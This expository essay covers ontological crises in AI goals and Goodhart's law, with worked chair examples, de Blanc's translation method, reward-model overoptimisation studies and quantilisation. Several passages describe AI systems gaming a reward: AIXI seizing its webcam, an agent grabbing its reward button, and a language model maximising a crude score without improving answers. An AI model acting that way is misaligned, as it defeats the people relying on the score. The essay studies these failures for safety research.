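A goal can survive a change in physical theory if it is stated only in high-level terms, as Demski and Garrabrant observed of people's values. Suppose the host's goal is a function V of the high-level state, so a room in exact state x is worth V(π(x)) to her. A new theory of physics changes what x contains, so someone has to supply a new map from the new low-level states to the old high-level ones. As long as the same rooms have enough chairs under the new map, V can stay the same.

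The host has a harder problem if her high-level model is replaced by one without chairs, because V then has nothing to apply to.

### When the high level changes

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's model contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its goal is a function of those. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The goal function was written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, but it now receives a list of particles, and the program crashes.

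Dai argues that people's everyday models contain three basic kinds of thing (Self, Other People and Dumb Matter) and that physics contains none of them. In the everyday model, pain works like a label attached to a person. Someone can be selfish just by treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else, whereas an agent that saw only particles would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

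On his account, people avoid the robot's crash because they keep their everyday model and consult physics for particular predictions, much as the host consults an engineer about a weld, so nobody has to decide exactly which movements of particles are pain. Dai doubts this will keep working if people can one day copy themselves many times or merge into group minds. For example, someone who believes in one vote per person would have to decide how many votes a woman and her thousand copies should get.

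Losing faith in God seems to be a crisis of this kind that many people have come through. Dai considers it mild because the believer's model loses only one kind of thing, but one of his readers gave a reason to think it can be severe. If a believer puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else, her other preferences hardly ever affect what she does until she stops believing, when they come to determine all of it. A small change in what a model contains can therefore change behaviour a great deal.

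Another reader said that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat apples. Dai's problem is easier to see in cases where everyday labels don't give an answer, such as the question of when a fetus or an animal begins to feel pain.

### A machine that wants diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, examines this question using a goal that seems easy to state. The task is to design a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

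AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives most weight to short programs that have predicted well. If it has a webcam, each program predicts the camera's output. One of these programs may contain a perfect model of every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for identifying diamonds in it. AIXI's designers could reward it for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it could get those by taking control of the webcam.

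The designers could instead require every hypothesis to use a format they understand. For example, each hypothesis might list every atom's type, with 6 for carbon, and the atoms bonded to it. The designers can then count the type-6 atoms that have four type-6 neighbours. In Arbital's example, people do this around 1900, before anyone knew about nuclei, and the resulting agent is called AIXI-atomic.

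None of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses contains a nucleus. When it sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, its best remaining hypothesis is a universe of simple atoms that contains an enormous computer, also built of simple atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody can say what it would do in our universe.

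Adding nuclear physics to the agent's hypotheses would not help by itself. Suppose the agent becomes 99.9999% sure that the world consists of nuclei and electrons. Such a world has no basic objects of type 6, so every action scores zero there. The remaining one-in-a-million chance of a giant computer then determines everything the agent does.

A chemist would simply decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus together with its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. The designers could specify today's physics by hand, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

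Another repair is to describe what a carbon atom should look like and have a program search each new model for it. Arbital's example is an object made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, bonded to four similar objects. But about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. In an ordinary diamond, about 5% of the atoms would not match the description, because they or one of their four neighbours would be carbon-13. Leaving neutrons out of the description fixes this, but only someone who already knows that neutrons don't matter to the goal would do that.

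Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so it is slightly heavier than ordinary carbon, but it forms the same bonds. An agent that is supposed to make diamond can know all this and still not know whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. We can know which parts of a human mind a chimpanzee has and which it lacks without knowing how much a mind with only some of the parts matters.

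The designers might define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, provided they can identify causes in the agent's model. But a picture has many causes, including the camera and the photographer. If the agent thinks a distant superintelligence may be simulating it, the simulator could be the most likely cause of its pictures. Alternatively, the agent could ask its programmers what they meant. But if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find any programmers in its new model.

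A realistic agent would have a multi-level model and describe things as atoms only when reasoning about chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably meet the problem long before it discovers new physics, because it would first find more efficient ways to represent diamonds.

One reader of the article thought the problem came mostly from the example. Diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for more complicated goals. If an agent learned what a programmer is from experience, it could use the same method to keep track of programmers after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to handwritten definitions, but learning from experience helps less with carbon-14, because examples collected before anyone knew about neutrons don't show whether neutrons matter.

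### Translating a goal by matching what actions do

Peter de Blanc introduced the term "ontological crisis" and proposed a way to compute the translation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. A table T lists these probabilities. The new state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes, which are listed in a table A. The old model has tables T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. Both models have the same possible actions and observations.

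The method looks for two probabilistic maps. The map φ gives, for each new state, the probabilities that it counts as each old state. The map ψ does the same from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is

U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U(o), taken over all old states o.

Good maps should let us use either model to predict what happens in the other. To predict what an action x does in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the old table, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new table gives directly. This is the commuting condition with an extra translation at the end. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations.

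To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p × log₂(p/q),

which is the average number of bits lost by someone who expects q when the truth is p. The method adds up the divergences for every starting state and chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where both sums run over all actions x. (The printed formula has different observation terms, which don't fit the sizes of the tables. The terms here follow the paper's explanation in words.)

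His example is a robot in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. Over ten runs, it stopped at several different maps. The table shows the best one, with two columns calculated from it. One gives the translated utility for a robot whose goal is to be as far right as possible, with the old squares worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other gives the probability that the route through the old model assigns to the correct square after a move to the right.

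| New square | Counts as old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is better | Probability given to the correct square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

For example, φ maps new square 2 to old square 2, and a move to the right leads to old square 3. But ψ maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3, the correct answer, with probability only 0.283.

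The robot's original goal carries over perfectly, and the robot goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc adds that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle square is recovered with probability only 0.28. The method works well here partly because the goal concerns a square the robot can recognise by sight.

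Thomas Colthurst (2013) replied with the example of a robot on a line of ten positions that turns out to have 100. The robot wants to get to the far end, so old position x is worth x. If each old position becomes a block of ten new ones, the translated utility jumps between blocks but stays flat within them, so the robot gains nothing by moving within a block. Colthurst would prefer utility to rise smoothly along the line. A commenter pointed out that de Blanc's map is probabilistic and need not produce such jumps, and the middle square's value of 1.5 supports this. But if the robot's steps are now a tenth as long, the example also involves steps of different sizes, which de Blanc lists among the problems still to solve.

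Colthurst proposes choosing among all the new utility functions whose average over each block equals the old value. The robot would need "meta-preferences" to choose well, such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple functions. The designer can get ideas for some of these from mathematics but has to supply the rest. For example, a robot that avoids gambling with one resource may discover a second resource, and its old goal doesn't determine whether it should gamble with that.

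He also thinks that scientists rarely need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. This is true of heat and of water, where finding that relation was a large part of the discovery. A learned model that is retrained may come with no explanation of how it relates to the previous version.

### When the best map is a bad one

The method always returns a map, even if nothing in the new model corresponds to the goal. Suppose the host believes in a ghost that is happy on days when she leaves a chair out for it and unhappy on other days, and that never affects anything she can see. She values a happy ghost at 1 and an unhappy one at 0. Her new model has no ghost, so for this purpose it has only one state. The map φ must give that state some probability p of counting as "happy". Adding up the divergences for both actions and both old states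 gives

2 log₂(1/p) + 2 log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which is smallest, at 4 bits, when p is one half. Her translated utility is then 0.5 whatever she does. She no longer has a reason to leave the chair out, which is sensible, but the translation alone doesn't tell her that the ghost was never there. She would have to notice that the best map still loses 4 bits.

There can also be several perfect maps. Suppose the host has her grandmother's chair and an exact copy, and wants the original in the dining room and the copy in the attic. Her model has two states, one for each arrangement. She can swap the chairs or leave them alone, and the two arrangements look the same. If her new model also has two such states, there are two maps with a total divergence of zero. One preserves her goal, and the other makes her want the copy in the dining room. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference,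 so his method provides no way to choose between them. The host could choose if her models also recorded where each chair came from.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, which applies when a person's values are a weighted sum of features. Suppose the host values each usable seat at 3, while an AI counts sound steel chairs, sound wooden chairs and cracked chairs. Adding the first two counts gives the number of usable seats, so the AI can value its three features at 3, 3 and 0. If the AI counted chairs without recording cracks, no exact translation would exist, because two rooms with the same count could have different numbers of usable seats. Finding no translation would still protect the goal better than getting a bad one without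 warning.

### Wanting what one will never observe

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which translates its own goal, a machine that helps a person has to translate that person's goal. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is hard even when the person is ideally rational. Her world model consists mostly of latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which she infers from what she sees and hears. Her values depend on those variables; for example, she wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

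A man might pay to have his name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If an engineer removes the plaque just before launch, the man will probably never find out, but he still won't have got what he wanted. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their causal models, suggests it may be reasonable to assume that an agent can always determine her own utility. Under that assumption, neither the plaque nor an ontological crisis is a problem, so the theory doesn't cover how to deal with them.

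Wentworth's person can even value the happiness of people she has never thought about. If her utility is a sum with one term for each person, and her decision affects only her neighbour, the other terms are the same for every option and she can ignore them. But this also means nobody can learn those terms by watching her choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) likewise says that what people reveal through their behaviour leaves many of their values undetermined, and treats this as a basic problem for machines that learn values from behaviour.

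The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to each latent variable in a person's model. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The AI could describe its possible actions and let the person rank them, but the person's model may be unable to represent some of those actions, as a medieval farmer's model could not have represented genetic engineering.

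Some latent variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, have no counterpart in the new model, but Wentworth expects many others to have one. A tree is a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, so even an alien could discover that examining one tree helps to predict the next. Later theorems about natural latents made part of this idea exact, but only for reasoners who make the same predictions.

A reader objected that a highly capable AI would understand English, so people could just tell it what they meant. Wentworth answered that understanding is not enough, because an AI trained to make someone press a button may know exactly what she wants from a fusion power plant and still give her a design whose side effects she won't notice until she has pressed it. The reader thought this was a separate problem of motivation. He imagined an alien who comes to understand human happiness perfectly through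 a long conversation but doesn't care about it.

The two problems should be treated separately, but the reader's answer to the first is incomplete. Another participant distinguished an AI that can predict how people will use a word from one whose concept applies to the same things as theirs. For example, an AI could use the word "chair" exactly as people do in every room it has seen and still disagree with them about whether an object that nobody has built yet would be a chair.

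Abram Demski made a different objection to Wentworth's essay. He thinks no outsider should impose a general method of translation, because how to deal with a changed model also depends on what the person wants. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person it is helping doesn't, she won't trust its plans, even if it has her goals exactly right. Demski therefore wants the AI to learn how people think they ought to revise their beliefs and goals, which may differ from how they actually revise them. People have some practice at such revision, because they have often valued things that turned out not to exist.

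Wentworth agreed that a fully satisfactory solution needed this, but he expected a general method to find most correspondences and to report an error when no correspondence existed. Such a method would handle the ghost better than de Blanc's does.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski also questions the assumption that a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to every possible physical configuration of the universe. His alternative assigns expected values directly to events such as "the guests have chairs", whatever the universe turns out to consist of. An agent that learns of a finer distinction then has to extend its values consistently, without translating them from scratch. Suppose a carbon atom in a diamond is worth 1, and the agent discovers that one in a hundred is carbon-13. If ordinary carbon is worth a and carbon-13 is worth b, consistency requires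 that

0.99a + 0.01b = 1.

The agent could set a and b both to 1, or set a to about 1.01 and b to 0. So this view removes the need for a complete physical description of the goal, but the agent still has to decide whether carbon-13 counts.

### Rescuing what people care about

In *Rescuing the utility function*, another Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposes a default for such decisions. If X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes X's place in what we value. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles in motion doesn't feel warm to them, so they might conclude that nothing is really warm and despair. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead accept that warmth is real but made of parts, as a sock is made of threads, and value the moving particles as they used to value warmth.

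Some goals are harder to carry over to the new model. If the species also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would find that this has little in common with the heat of a fire. It could go on valuing both, or decide that it had cared about only one of them.

The default also doesn't mean replacing every mistaken idea with its nearest substitute. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. A person who had decided that caloric was what made warmth good shouldn't start to value electricity because it resembles a fluid. Yudkowsky suggests that she go back to the feelings she had before she adopted the false theory and work out what they apply to in the real world. He recommends the same to someone who believed that "good" means "commanded by God" and no longer believes in God.

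How far back to look for mistaken premises is an open question. Yudkowsky notes that Christian beliefs about souls helped people conclude that slavery is wrong. Someone who discarded every moral conclusion that people had reached with the help of a mistaken premise might lose some of the best ones.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree that people care about the actual state of the world, and that something can matter without being a basic part of physics, but they are trying to answer different questions. Wentworth wants to know what in the world a person's concept corresponds to, and hopes a general method can find it. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with how that person should feel about it once she knows. His rule is little help to a machine that can't yet identify Y, and Wentworth's method wouldn't settle what to do about the ghosts.

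Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone is no reason to rescue the goal, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about moving particles. His argument is aimed at people who haven't made up their minds, and who will probably find it silly to end up caring about nothing.

Dai is less confident, because evolution put people's models together piecemeal. There may be no way to translate their values that is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary choices, and those people might then be right to despair. One of his readers thought the problem was instead that too many translations would be acceptable, as plenty of new goals would still have the robot collecting change in its owner's house. The examples of carbon-13 and the grandmother's chair support this reader, since each had several consistent answers.

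Some recent programs revise their idea of a goal along with the rest of their model. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The agent keeps hypotheses about which objects exist, what its actions do and what counts as winning, partly in ordinary language and partly as code, and can change any of them. This avoids the crash that stopped Dai's robot. But each game's designer has already decided what counts as winning, so the agent only has to discover it. By contrast, if the host learns that her world contains no chairs of the kind she imagined, she has to decide for herself what she wants her guests to sit on.

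## What goes wrong when a high-level goal is pursued hard?

A goal can fail even if nobody replaces the model it was stated in. Suppose a hotel wants chairs that last ten years. Its buyer can't wait that long, so she pays a chair maker for every chair that passes a load test. In the past, 95% of the chairs that passed lasted ten years. Then the maker finds a glue that gets every chair through the test, although only 10% of the glued chairs last ten years. Going by her records, the buyer would still estimate that a passing chair has a 95% chance of lasting.

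### Averages that stop being true

The buyer values a high-level state, "passed", by averaging over the chairs it usually covers. Let v(x) be the true value of a low-level state x, which here is 1 if the chair will last ten years and 0 if it won't. The usual value of a high-level state y is

A₀(y) = Σ p₀(x|y) × v(x), taken over all x with π(x) = y,

where p₀(x|y) is the usual probability of the details x among the cases that count as y. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) defines the reward of a merged state in the same way, as a weighted average over the detailed states behind it.

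A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as the maker's way of building chairs. A new policy can change how often each high-level state occurs, which we write P₁(y), and also the mixture of details behind it, p₁(x|y). Let A₁(y) be the average value under the new mixture. The buyer expects Σ P₁(y) × A₀(y) but gets Σ P₁(y) × A₁(y), so her error is

Σ P₁(y) × [A₀(y) − A₁(y)], taken over all high-level states y.

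The error is zero if the true value depends only on the summary, because both averages are then equal whatever the details are. It is also zero if the details remain typical under the new policy, so that p₁(x|y) = p₀(x|y). The first condition applies to the learners we met earlier, which can safely merge states if each action has the same long-run value in all of them. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that such a learner can compute its averages from any mixture of details, even if the summary is not a closed description.

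Otherwise, the size of the error is at most

Σ P₁(y) × R(y) × D(y).

R(y) is the difference between the best and worst true values among the low-level states that count as y. D(y) is the share of probability that has moved between these states, or ½ Σ |p₁(x|y) − p₀(x|y)|. The bound holds because the most harmful possible shift moves that share from the best states to the worst.

Suppose three-quarters of the maker's chairs used to pass, and the buyer scrapped the rest. The average value of a chair was then 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. Now that every chair passes, she expects 0.95 and gets 0.10, so her error is 0.85. The values range from 0 to 1, so R is 1. If we sort the passing chairs only by whether they will last, D is 0.85 and the bound is exact. If we also record the glue, which no earlier chair contained, D is 1 and the bound is slightly too high.

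### Why the highest score attracts errors

An option's score is its true value plus the summary's error for that option. Choosing the option with the highest score therefore favors large overestimates as well as high value.

This can be fairly harmless. Suppose true quality and error vary independently and by the same amount from one design to the next. The best-scoring of 100 designs will score about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average on the test, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above average. The buyer will be disappointed, but she will still have a better chair than if she had compared ten designs. Demski and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. If the buyer knows how large the errors usually are, she can correct for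 them, in this case by halving each score's distance from the average.

Extremal Goodhart is a separate problem, in which a search leaves the range where the score and the aim go together. The glue is an example. Suppose ordinary designs have pass rates between 60% and 90%, and 95% of their passing chairs last. One design in 1,000 uses the glue. The maker picks a number of designs at random and builds the one with the highest pass rate.

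| Designs compared | Value expected from the load test | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A short search helps because it mostly finds better ordinary designs, but a long one almost certainly includes designs that use the glue, which do better on the test than any ordinary design. The maker doesn't have to intend any harm, or even know why the glued chairs pass.

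Weak optimisation doesn't always help first, however, because how much damage an error does depends on how soon the search reaches it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out an exact example with a handful of possible outputs and two faulty scores, each overrating some output by 0.9. The first score favours bad outputs that are rare to begin with. As optimisation increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. The second score overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

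A new policy is also an intervention, so here again a summary fails because somebody acts outside the range it was tested on.

### A broken gauge is a different fault

If the testing machine had a broken gauge and recorded a pass for chairs that had collapsed, the buyer would be wrong about the chairs' high-level state, and she could fix the error by repairing the gauge. With the glue, every recorded pass is real, so a perfect machine would give the same results.

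Research on machine learning makes a similar distinction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. An agent may cause the corruption itself by seizing the button its programmers press to reward it, which is known as wireheading. Demski and Garrabrant describe a remedy by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent scores the expected results of each plan with its current rule. A plan to seize the button then scores badly, because the rule gives no points for a pressed button. But this remedy would not stop the maker from using the glue, because the buyer's own rule gives a plan 0.95 for each chair that passes.

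The buyer's model still contains chairs, passes and years of use, and she knows exactly what she wants from them, so this is not an ontological crisis either.

### Measuring how far a learned score can be trusted

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The reward model summarises what people want, and developers optimise the language model's answers to score well on it. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that as optimisation increased, the true quality of the answers rose at first, then fell.

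Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. Asking people to judge a million answers would be expensive, so they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true aim. This model chose between pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and they trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices.

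They then collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each small model, they picked the answer it ranked highest out of two, four and so on up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true gain across these sample sizes.

Their theory predicts a limit on this gain. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the usual ones, so it measures how far selection has moved from typical behaviour. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and in this model they provide no information about any others. Once the search has found the best relevant answer among those, further optimisation can't improve the true result.

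The data fitted this well. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A curve based on ln M fitted the smallest model almost as well, at 99.0%. Its results therefore show that the returns from more data diminish rapidly, but they don't settle the exact formula.

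The main weakness is that the "true" aim was also a network's score. The 70-billion-parameter model may share some mistakes with the smaller ones, and people would notice different faults. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted existing answers, rather than training a model to produce new ones.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the gap between score and aim while training a model for legal reasoning. The score rewarded surface features of the answers, making it cruder than a reward model trained on preferences. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the score averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model had learned almost perfectly what the score measured, with no visible effect on whether its answers were right.

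A developer who could see the true reward would stop at its peak. But *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which analyses the same method of picking the best of many answers, warns that it may be impossible to know where the peak is, especially for a single question.

### Adding what the summary leaves out

The buyer could record whether each chair is welded or glued and keep a separate average for each kind. This would account for the glue, but she would have to inspect the joints and test some glued chairs, since her old records contain none.

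Every extra variable also spreads her records more thinly. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce about a million high-level states, so records of 10,000 chairs would leave nearly all of them empty. The maker may then find a weld that looks sound but is thin. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that this happens systematically, because a score compresses what people want and optimisation pushes a model towards whatever the score leaves out.

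Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that a designer can patch any single failure she knows about, but say there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that specifying a safe goal for a very capable agent takes at least D/a bits, where a is the agent's highest average chance of bringing about any one outcome, and D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Suppose safety requires a score of 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal scores roughly 0.01, and a is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits.

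That much information would fit in a small photograph. The prohibitive total for a software-writing agent comes from supposing that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that learning one group's value reveals nothing about another's. People do infer the value of some outcomes from others. A buyer who finds that damp softens the glue will be suspicious of glued stools and shelves too. The theorem is therefore a poor estimate of how much a designer would have to specify, though it is still a good argument against relying on a list of patches.

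### Choosing among typical actions

Another remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor's proposal, quantilisation, starts with a base distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as the designs that ordinary makers build. A quantiliser ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. Each action above the cut-off gets its usual probability P(x) divided by q, and actions tied at the cut-off share what is left. No action's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If c(x) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

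expected harm ≤ Σ (P(x)/q) × c(x) = (usual expected harm)/q.

A quantiliser that keeps the top 10% does at most ten times the usual harm on average, and one that keeps the top 1% does at most a hundred times. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, no other strategy that limits harm in this way does better.

We can try this on the earlier designs. The harm is how much the load test overrates a design, which is 0.85 for the glue and zero for the rest.

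| Fraction of designs kept | Chance of picking the glue | Limit on expected harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.00085 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.0085 | 0.83 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 0.085 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Keeping the top 10% gives nearly the best value any honest design can offer, about 0.855. But somebody has to choose the fraction without seeing the last column. Demski and Garrabrant compare the fraction to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, until the system suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open the question of when an agent could learn to set its own threshold.

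Quantilisation also misses most rare good ideas. If one maker in a million would think of a much better joint, a quantiliser that keeps the top 10% will choose it only once in 100,000 tries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that such limits will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The method also depends heavily on the base distribution, and MIRI notes that it does badly in repeated games. If a quantiliser makes ten separate choices, keeping the top 10% each time, a particular harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

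Limited optimisation can still be worthwhile. Marklund and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that however little information a designer provides about her aim, optimising some score by a limited amount would do better than acting without any information. The theorem doesn't establish which score to use or how far to optimise it.

### Checking the details afterwards

The buyer could also keep the load test and track how long a few chairs last. Five would be enough to detect the glue. If 95% of passing chairs still lasted, the chance that two or fewer of the five would last is about one in 860, compared with 99% when the glue is used.

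She would need few chairs but a lot of time, and the maker might have sold thousands before enough of hers had broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out the same problem with judging software by how it performs in use, and adds that such results exist only for work that somebody approved. A buyer who rejects every chair that fails the load test will never learn whether some of them would have lasted. This remedy is also no use if the first failure does irreversible damage.

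Updating the average after each change of policy can cause mistakes of its own. In an example adapted from Hutter, a chair is in good or poor condition each morning. Hard use is worth 1 if the chair is good and 1/6 if it is poor, and always leaves it poor. Gentle use is worth 1/2 if the chair is good and 0 if it is poor, and leaves it good or poor with equal chance. Someone who cares only about today should use the chair hard whatever its condition. But if she records only the average result of each policy, hard use scores 1/6, because the chair is always poor, and gentle use scores 1/4. Her records are a good guide to the long-run average, but they would lead her to choose gentle use, which is worth less today.

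*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) describes a learner that cycles between policies for a related reason. It merges states, estimates their values under its current policy, and then changes the policy so much that it visits a different mixture of states, for which the estimates are no longer accurate. In one example, it switches between bad policies forever. Smaller changes keep the old estimates more accurate. The hotel could similarly let the maker change one joint at a time, but it would have to wait up to ten years after each change unless it found a faster way to age a chair.
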